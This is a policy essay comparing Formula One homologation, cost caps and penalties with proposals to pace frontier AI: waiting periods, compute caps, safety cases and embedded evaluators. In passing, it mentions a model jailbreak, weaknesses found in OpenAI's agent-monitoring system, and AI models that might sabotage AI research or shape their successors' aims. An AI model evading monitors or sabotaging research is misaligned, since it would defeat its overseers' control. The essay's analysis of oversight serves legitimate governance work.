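| 6–8% | 2 | 2 | Up to $6.35 million |
| 8–10% | 2 | 2 | Up to $8 million |
| 10% or more | 2 | 2 | Up to $11 million |

In 2026 a manufacturer in the bottom row could also bring forward up to $8 million from later periods. Upgrades expire if the manufacturer doesn't use them in the season the FIA granted them for. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's head of single-seater racing, stresses that a slower manufacturer doesn't get extra fuel or a lighter car, so it still has to design a better engine. The FIA adjusted the scheme mid-season to help struggling manufacturers, and Autosport's *Honda gets extra F1 power unit help after FIA tweaks rules* names Honda as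 the likely beneficiary.

### Permission before release

American practice already resembles homologation in its timing. The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June 2026 gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, as Conner described in Lawfare. But when officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, they judged who would use the model as well as the model itself, whereas the FIA judges only the engine. They approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

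The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable model that month raised a different difficulty. The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed a jailbreak, a way of getting round its safeguards. In *AI #173*, Mowshowitz argued that this was impossible because nobody can cleanly separate the skill of defending software from the skill of attacking it. Anthropic could therefore either stop trying to block such requests or remove much of Fable's ability to program. Fable did return, but the episode shows that it can be hard to tell a developer what would make its model acceptable, whereas a racing team whose car is 1.5 kilograms too light knows exactly how to comply.

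The European Union's AI Act has a more formal procedure, conformity assessment. It applies to uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, deciding who gets credit or running part of a medical device. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For most uses on the Act's list, the provider carries out the assessment itself. If it later modifies the system substantially, it must repeat the assessment, unless it planned the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. This exception is similar to Formula One's list of permitted changes.

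The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws. An amendment postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July.

Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act would not cap capability even if it applied today, because it only covers a particular use of a model. A company could fail to get a model approved for choosing job candidates and still sell the same model as a general assistant. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must test for serious risks and reduce them, but do not need approval before release.

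Amodei's proposal covers the models themselves, including unreleased ones. In June, Anthropic had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was no longer enough for companies to publish their safety practices. Under the legislation Amodei outlined in November, a company would have to assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would also examine the model. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

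Lifland supports that power but thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still rather have the government make them than leave each company to weigh the dangers of its own work. Governments already regulate some products long before anyone can buy them. An American drug company, for example, must send its plans to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days before it gives a new drug to its first human volunteers.

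David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, answers that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But a queue delays harmless models along with dangerous ones, and how long they wait depends on staffing rather than on anyone's view of the risk. Someone who wants to slow AI down might still welcome the delay.

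### What would an approver freeze?

In one respect a model is easier to freeze than an engine, because changes are easier to detect. The FIA has to allow for wear and manufacturing tolerances when it compares two engines, but a model's weights are a file of numbers that can be copied exactly. A computer can reduce this file to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers change. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that developers submit the hash of each new version to an auditor, who could later confirm that a model was the approved one without holding a copy.

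Freezing a model's weights doesn't freeze its abilities, however, because they also depend on the software around it and how long it is allowed to work. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that many AI laws assumed capability would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were starting to get more from models by letting them reason for longer. Approving a fixed set of weights would also fail to account for those gains.

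Developers also have good reasons to change a model's weights after approval. They retrain models to correct faults, including safety faults, and many let customers train a version on their own data. A strict freeze would stop a company from repairing an approved model. If the rules allowed repairs, the company could describe an improvement as a fix, as Renault did.

An approver can't judge an AI model by its design. An engineer can calculate an engine's compression ratio from the drawings, but nobody can determine a model's abilities from its architecture or weights. The approver has to run the model and rely on test results, which can be misleading.

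Aircraft certification, which Amodei takes as a model, has had trouble with a product that changed during the process. Boeing's early safety analysis assumed that some flight-control software on the 737 MAX could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after test flights, and some of the officials assessing the aircraft did not know about the change. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI developer can retrain a model in days, much faster than the months Boeing took to make that change.

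### A new model every twelve days

The FIA approved engines from five manufacturers for 2026, at the start of rules meant to last five years. Google DeepMind alone released four models in seven weeks that autumn, the fourth being Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. That is about one every 12 days. If each model needed a 30-day review, the approver would be examining two or three Google models at any time. With a 90-day review, it would be examining seven. If five companies released models at that rate, about 12 would be under review at any time with 30-day reviews, and about 37 with 90-day reviews.

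Five companies could plausibly keep up that rate. A single newsletter from 19 November, *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), listed one recent model from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and two from Google.

The approver could review only models that are much more capable than their predecessors. In annawang's plan, the rules would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to go through the process. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. This would spare the approver from reviewing most minor releases, but somebody would still have to test every model to learn which ones were minor, because a model's name doesn't show how much it has improved. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above Gemini 4 Argon on its index, although both belong to the same generation.

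### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, officials avoid much of this work because they count days instead of deciding whether each model is safe. In Amodei's version, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially.

Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At the mild end, Anthropic has for years used its models to make calculations on its chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end, models would build their successors without anyone intervening or understanding what was happening. He thinks companies may soon be able to do this and wants a rule that stops them well short of it. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the waiting period "a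 control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

The proposal by annawang is stricter in one way, because during a waiting period it would forbid all internal use of a new version except safety testing. The period would begin when the developer filed the hash. It would last 10 days at first and might rise to 90. Longer waits would help testers find problems that appear slowly, such as those involving swarms of agents, long tasks or memory. In an emergency, such as the need to counter a model that was already doing damage, the auditor could release one named version early. Besides slowing development, the waiting period would give testers time, which an engine freeze isn't meant to do.

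Neither version stops development. Under annawang's rule, a developer may keep training a model during the wait, and each new version has its own wait. A company that filed a new version every week under a 60-day rule would have nothing new to use for the first two months. After that, it would always have a version between 60 and 67 days old. The rule makes a company do its research with slightly outdated models, and how much this slows the company depends on how much worse those models are than its newest ones.

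The two existing sets of estimates both come from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland's group estimated when AI could do AI research as well as the best people, and when it could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock ran the model separately for superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
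|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Lifland's figures are medians with a wide spread. For the longer period, he generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to an AI model. The 14-day figures rest on the assumption that a company kept waiting throughout the period of rapid progress. The two sets roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the same model.

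An example with invented figures shows why the later milestones move further. Suppose a company's newest model would let it do research three times as fast as it could without AI, but the best model it is allowed to use makes it only 2.5 times as fast. It then works at five sixths of its possible speed, so six months' progress takes a little over seven months. Now suppose progress has sped up, and the newest model would make research ten times as fast, while a model 60 days older makes it five times as fast. A month's progress then takes two months. The same waiting period slows research much more when models are improving quickly, which is when Amodei most wants a slowdown.

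Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposal would not provide the extra year or two he has asked for, since researchers can keep working with a model that is only slightly behind. Lifland also wants a longer wait but calls Anthropic's 14 days "non-negligible" and values the practice it will give the company. In August, Lifland and colleagues had suggested nine months, partly because a long wait delays the moment when a model is capable enough to sabotage AI research or to shape the next model to share its aims.

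Anyone drafting a waiting period must also decide whom it binds. elifland and romeo distinguish a lag on internal use from a uniform one that also delays release to customers. If the lag bound only the developer's own staff, a rival could buy access to the new model and use it for research before the company that made it could. The drafters must also define "significantly more capable". If the rule compared each model with the best in the industry, a company that was behind could use its new models at once and catch up more easily, much as the FIA's extra upgrades help a struggling engine manufacturer. Companies that were behind would have to wait like the leaders if each model were compared only with the same company's earlier ones.

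### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to better protect its weights and improve the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees off work on advancing the frontier, many of them to alignment. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, adds that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer, by contrast, followed the attack on Hugging Face.

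Lifland's model suggests that the six-week training delay matters less than the 14 days. He estimates that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The main reason is a software overhang, since Anthropic's other research continues and the January run will benefit from it. The company loses six weeks of help from the new model. If that model would have made research 6% faster, to take an invented figure, getting it 42 days late would set research back by about two and a half days. A waiting period causes a similar loss with every new model, and the loss grows as the models become more useful. The calculation would be different if the postponed model were the first dangerous one, since the full six weeks would then count as delay.

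Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that a company can usefully pause on its own. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he distinguishes a halt to frontier training runs from one that also covers small-scale capabilities research. Anthropic has chosen a temporary version of the narrower halt. Irving points out that a company acting alone can define a pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. He would move staff to alignment and products, as Anthropic has partly done, and resume training if nobody else paused.

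The delay may therefore be more valuable as a demonstration than as a way to slow capability progress. It also gives Anthropic time to secure its weights, a benefit that a model of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure.

### Safety cases or limits on inputs?

Waiting periods and compute caps apply to a company no matter how safe its models are. Amodei would put more weight on blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, would also rather block the internal use of models than move compute away from research, mainly as part of a system based on assessing risk. Under such a system, the developer would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

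In principle, requiring a safety case is better targeted than capping compute. A compute cap holds back harmless experiments along with dangerous ones, whereas a safety case requirement stops only what the developer can't defend as safe. It also rewards safer developers by letting them continue. Under the maximum risk level that Lifland and colleagues would ideally set, companies would have a reason to agree on a safer kind of AI, even one that was ten times less efficient, because it would lower each company's assessed risk. Under a compute cap, a company that switched to that AI would get only a tenth as much out of its allowance.

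The AI Futures Project's objection, in Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is about timing. Westover imagines a magic box that can tell whether using a model in a certain way would cause direct harm, and argues that blocking only the models it flagged would still be a mistake. A thief could steal a company's methods before the company built anything dangerous, and Westover notes that outsiders have recently broken into Anthropic's systems. Waiting to stop until models are about to become dangerous also leaves no margin, like braking only when the car is near a cliff. Other countries also have little reason to believe companies that only promise to stop later, and may have too little time to negotiate at that point.

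Amodei's proposal addresses some of this. His risk assessments would cover security and begin when training does, so a company with weak security could fail an assessment before it had a dangerous model that could be stolen.

Nobody knows how to show that a very capable model is safe, and this is the harder objection to approving models like engines. Formula One requires a new car's survival cell, the structure around the driver, to pass crash tests before it can race. Engineers know roughly what forces a driver can survive, so officials can set the tests in advance. Nobody has equivalent knowledge about AI. Westover expects auditors to make unprincipled decisions under heavy pressure to let development continue, leaving companies to carry on much as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors might also favour some companies, or hold a safe model back for too long.

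How serious this is depends partly on how far careful work can reduce the danger. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, though he agrees that safeguards solve most problems with today's models. If Amodei is right, a competent auditor can look for companies that have made those choices. Otherwise, even the most careful company may have no good safety case, and a system that always accepts a safety case in the end is worse than useless.

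Westover would start with cruder limits. One is a six-month lag on using new models for AI research, and another is a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for that research. A third would cut spending on research compute to nothing, or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Auditors would have much less to argue about, because a model's age is a matter of fact. Somebody would still have to judge the risk to choose the six months or the 10%, but the government would make that judgement once, in public, before any particular company's model depended on it. Westover accepts that it would be better still for a competent body to keep deciding how much research was wise, but doesn't think people could agree on such a body or write it into law.

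### Using several methods together

Amodei and Lifland are closer than they appear in their essays. Amodei's list includes a waiting period, and Lifland supports giving the government power to block models. The August plan by Lifland and colleagues begins with simple limits on inputs and moves to risk assessments once people know how to do them. That order seems sensible, because a compute cap can take effect while evaluators are still learning what makes a good safety case.

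The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would combine the methods differently, first specifying which kinds of automated AI research were likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff to serving customers, building applications or making automated research safer. Limits on inputs would apply only when the evidence justified them, which makes them easier to accept but leaves them dependent on the same immature measurements.

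elifland and romeo rate compute caps as about as good as lags, or slightly better, and say that if one is much easier to achieve, people should push for that one. A lag looks easier, since Anthropic has already adopted a short one and the rule fits in a sentence. But it isn't much easier to check, because a company could ignore it on unmonitored chips, as Lifland warns of nearly every pacing plan. Dean and Larsen therefore propose using their compute disclosures to verify lags as well as caps. An auditor who holds the hash of every approved model still has to find out which model is running on the company's chips.

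## Would inspectors and penalties deter a breach in AI as they do in sport?

Compute caps and waiting periods depend on someone detecting breaches and imposing penalties that outweigh the gains. A developer considering a breach will weigh how likely it is to be caught, how large the penalty would be and how soon it would come. Punishment in sport often comes late, and that delay would matter more in AI.

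### How sport catches cheats

Formula One's stewards work at the track and can punish a driver during the race. Chatham House adds that investigations are usually quick, and that teams and drivers readily report one another. In 2020 Renault complained that Racing Point had copied its brake ducts from the previous year's Mercedes. The stewards agreed, fined Racing Point €400,000 and took away 15 championship points. Renault had a motive to complain because it was competing with Racing Point for third place, and its engineers knew what to look for.

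Evidence from insiders tends to arrive later. At the 2008 Singapore Grand Prix, Renault had Nelson Piquet Jr crash on purpose to help his teammate Fernando Alonso, who won. Piquet gave the FIA a statement the following summer, as the team was dropping him, and received immunity. By then the 2008 results were final, so Alonso kept his win. Felipe Massa, who had lost that year's title by a single point, was still pursuing a legal claim over it in a London court in 2025.

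Other sports reopen old results more readily. The International Olympic Committee stores athletes' samples for up to ten years and retests them as methods improve. Lance Armstrong lost his seven Tour de France titles in 2012, seven years after the last of them, and cycling's governing body did not reassign them. The Australian walker Jared Tallent came second over 50 kilometres at the 2012 Olympics and received the gold medal in 2016, after the Russian winner was disqualified. Tallent lost four years in which he might have earned money as an Olympic champion, but the record now lists him as the winner.

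### Red Bull's overspend

The 2021 Formula One season ended on 12 December, when Max Verstappen of Red Bull beat Lewis Hamilton to the drivers' title in the last race. On 10 October 2022, almost ten months later, the FIA announced that Red Bull had exceeded the 2021 cost cap. Verstappen had won his second title the day before, according to Formula 1's timeline.

Red Bull had overspent by £1,864,000, or 1.6%, Sports Illustrated (2022) reported. The team had failed to claim a £1.4 million tax credit, which the FIA accepted would have reduced the excess to 0.37%. The FIA corrected the team's accounts in 13 areas, including catering, sick pay and unused parts, but found no bad faith, dishonesty or deliberate concealment, according to The Checkered Flag (2022). The FIA also recognised that the team had cooperated and that the rules were in their first full year (Formula 1, *Red Bull enter Agreement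 with FIA over breach of 2021 Financial Regulations*).

Red Bull and the FIA settled on 26 October. Red Bull gave up any right to appeal and, according to BreakingNews.ie (2022), avoided the risk of a harsher punishment. The FIA's rules do not allow it to deduct points in a settlement, so Verstappen kept his 2021 title. Red Bull had to pay $7 million within 30 days, and its aerodynamic testing allowance fell by 10% for 12 months. The fine did not count towards the team's cost cap, according to Motor Sport Magazine, so it did not reduce what the team could spend on the car.

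The fine was about three times the overspend. The testing cut was smaller than it sounds, because it applied to Red Bull's own allowance. As the leading team, Red Bull already had only 70% of the standard allowance. The cut reduced its wind tunnel runs from 224 to about 202 in each period of roughly two months, while the second-placed team had 240. Christian Horner, who ran Red Bull, said the cut could slow the car by a quarter to half a second a lap.

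Red Bull won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, with the testing cut in force for most of the season. It scored 860 points, and Mercedes came second with 409. In 2024 Red Bull fell to third in the constructors' championship, although Verstappen won the drivers' title again. The lost testing may have contributed, since a car's development depends on work done many months before. But McLaren had also improved greatly, and Red Bull would have had the smallest testing allowance even without the penalty, because it kept winning.

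The FIA found no team over the cap in 2022 or 2023. Red Bull's penalty may have deterred the other teams, or the teams may simply have learned to account correctly for costs such as catering. A penalty for an honest mistake mainly encourages better bookkeeping. A team that meant to cheat might have decided that a championship was worth a $7 million fine and the loss of 22 wind tunnel runs per period, although it could not have counted on such a lenient penalty for a deliberate breach. The threat of losing points for a larger overspend probably deters teams more than what happened to Red Bull.

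### What carries over to the next season

Slow penalties can still work in sport because every team starts each season with no points. Red Bull's extra spending in 2021 didn't help it much with the next car, since new technical rules for 2022 made every team start its design again.

An AI developer can keep what it gains from a breach even if a regulator makes it delete the model. American regulators have already used this penalty, which is something like annulling a result in sport. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. A regulator could do the same to a model trained in breach of a cap. But by then the model might have written code for its successor or produced training data, and the company's researchers would remember which methods had worked. If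 somebody had stolen the weights, or the company had published them, the copies would remain in use. Deletion also wouldn't undo any harm the model had already helped to cause, such as an attack on a hospital.

A head start may also become more valuable with time. Suppose a company breaks a cap and gets two months ahead, and its rivals follow the same path two months behind. If AI has made everyone's research five times as fast by the time the auditors finish, that two-month lead represents as much progress as ten months did before. The lead also lengthens if the company can turn it into something its rivals lack, such as income to buy more chips, and shortens if they copy its methods.

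The regulator could try a handicap, as the FIA did. If a 10% cut in research compute slowed the company by 10%, it would take 20 months to cancel a two-month lead. Under the formula that Tadepalli uses, a 10% cut slows progress by less than 5% if research labour stays the same, so the handicap would have to last about three and a half years. Halving the company's research compute would cancel the lead in under eight months. A harsh enough handicap could therefore restore the order of the competitors, if the regulator had the power to impose it, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that already existed.

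### Are leads already compounding?

The most detailed evidence is METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Lorica stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

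By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment.

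By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because AI can contribute a large part of a company's progress without raising the overall rate if the other sources of progress are shrinking. Google had also released several models in the meantime. An executive's interview about his new models is weaker evidence than a measured index, though his information is more recent.

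Even METR's estimate does not show that a lead compounds. Anthropic's acceleration would widen the gap only if its rivals accelerated less, and Kavukcuoglu's remark suggests that Google may be accelerating too. Arbel and Tokson's examples of copying are also evidence against a lasting lead. But even if no lead lasts, faster progress across the industry makes the FIA's timetable too slow. If AI companies are improving their models twice as fast as before, a ten-month wait for the auditors gives a cheating company time to make what used to be 20 months of progress. Inspectors need to notice a breach within weeks, so they probably have to work on site at the AI companies.

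### Inspectors with employees' access

Embedded evaluators are the only inspection practice that a company can introduce without waiting for a governing body, because they require only a contract. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as a reason for them, and called them the key step in making any commitment to pacing verifiable. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

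Embedded evaluators are supposed to reduce that control. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and use it, and talk to staff. An auditor who sees only a finished model can do little of this, and might not learn that the company has trained another.

On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent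 chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

Other developers had given outsiders access before, for narrower purposes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses that OpenAI did not know about. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found new weaknesses.

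The White House Accord commits its signatories to less than Amodei asks of them. They promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies will hire them by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews. The companies could presumably keep that promise by hiring a firm that visits for two weeks a year. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Amodei has since made embedded evaluators one of his five principles for legislation.

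### What the insiders saw

For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. But they found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could have trusted that monitoring too much.

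Anthropic engaged Jurkovic and colleagues before it announced the new arrangement, and they did not have employee-like access. Anthropic kept the right to veto their review, although it removed nothing. Their findings came from reading one confidential document, so a better-placed inspector could learn at least as much.

A second comparison concerns the speed of research, which matters more for a capability cap. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, and said it might plausibly have passed two overall. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's public statement was defensible,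 but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to a factor of two.

Thresholds matter because companies tie their safeguards to them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sport has the same problem when a car is a few grams under the weight limit, but there the FIA weighs the car on its own scales.

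Access also makes companies check themselves more carefully. While collecting records for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its own search had missed, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In May, METR had concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its argument about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

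The public still has to take much of this on trust. To assess research speed, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Racing teams also keep their designs secret, and rivals accept the FIA's word that a car is legal, but the FIA can inspect any part of the car. METR, as Lorica points out, did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

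### Inspectors in banks

Amodei's precedent is bank supervision. The American agencies that supervise the largest banks keep teams of examiners in the banks' offices all year. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, roughly ten times as many as METR has at Anthropic. The banks must open their books and pay fees to fund the supervision. If an examiner finds something seriously wrong, the agency can order the bank to stop, remove its managers or, as a last resort, close it.

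Banks with resident examiners still get into trouble. The 65 examiners at JPMorgan did not prevent its London office from losing about $6 billion on derivatives in 2012, partly because the bank was slow to tell them about the trades. Supervisors saw many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, but they were too slow to force the bank to act. An AI company's evaluators could fail in either way, and at present they have no power to make the company act.

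Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Accounting rules would disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people whose books he was checking. Gyges wrote in mid-September, before METR's new access began, and the reviews that followed were more critical than he might have expected. His point about revocable access still holds, because an evaluator who has to keep the company's goodwill may hesitate just when a finding would be most damaging.

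METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that Accenture already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Yet Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators rule out financial or operational dependence on the company. The company admits that pooled or government money would be better, but says neither is available yet. A compulsory fee like the banks' would solve this, but somebody would need the legal authority to collect it.

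There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about both the science and the evaluators' independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells the kind of accredited assessment that might solve this problem. Racing teams don't choose their inspectors, but an AI company that can choose among evaluators has some reason to prefer a lenient one.

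Inspectors can also leak secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator who works at several companies would know more of the industry's secrets than any single developer, and would therefore be an attractive target for thieves.

All this improves the chance of detection much more than it increases the penalty. If METR published a finding against a company, the company would suffer some embarrassment. Under California's SB 53, the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. Red Bull paid a $7 million fine for breaking Formula 1's cost cap, almost 5% of the cap itself. The same share of a $10 billion AI research budget would be nearly $500 million.

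### Rivals and staff

Formula One teams can photograph each other's cars, and they know what a sudden gain in speed ought to require. AI companies see much less of their competitors. A company can test a rival's released model, but it may still not know how the rival improved it. It can also detect attempts to copy its own model, as Anthropic did when it traced thousands of fraudulent accounts. But it can't see a model that a rival uses only internally. Rivals also have a reason to make false accusations, so somebody would have to investigate each one, and embedded evaluators could do this faster than anyone else.

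Employees know far more, because a large training run involves many people and is hard to hide from the rest of the company, and researchers often move between developers. Many employees are willing to speak publicly about the dangers, as the signatures on the pacing letter show. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed that letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and reporting one's own employer for breaking a limit takes much more courage than signing it.

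Reporting a breach may also cost employees money, because many own shares in the company they would be reporting. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and threatened to cancel their vested shares if they refused. It dropped the practice after the press found out. SB 53 now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. American securities law goes further by giving whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million, which might be enough to compensate an engineer for a lost career. A similar reward for reporting a hidden training run would require large penalties to fund it. A cheaper option is immunity, which the FIA offered Piquet.

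### A share of the money

Teams also stay within Formula One's rules because they share its income. The sport paid them about $1.27 billion in 2024, an average of more than $120 million each, and a team that left or was expelled would lose its share. AI developers have no shared income to lose, so they lack this reason to comply.

AI companies could create a penalty by sharing revenue, since a company that broke the capability limit could forfeit its share. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $100 million and the loser normally gets nothing. If each paid half its revenue into a common fund that they divided equally, the winner would end up with $75 million and the loser with $25 million. This would halve the difference between winning and losing, which would weaken the incentive to race for the lead.

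The leading company would pay in more than it got back, so it would have little reason to join. The arrangement would also be illegal without an exemption. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, for pooling their profits. Congress exempted such arrangements between newspapers the following year, on the grounds that one of the papers would otherwise fail. The leading AI companies could not make that argument, and would have to justify an exemption on safety grounds instead.

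A deposit would be simpler. Each company could place, say, $1 billion with an outside body and lose it if it broke the limit. If the chance of detection were one half, the deposit would deter any breach worth less than $500 million to the company. A few months' lead might be worth more than that to a developer with tens of billions in revenue, so the deposit would have to be larger or detection more certain. Someone would also have to rule that a breach had occurred. The evaluators already inside the company would be the natural choice, as long as the company couldn't remove them before they ruled.
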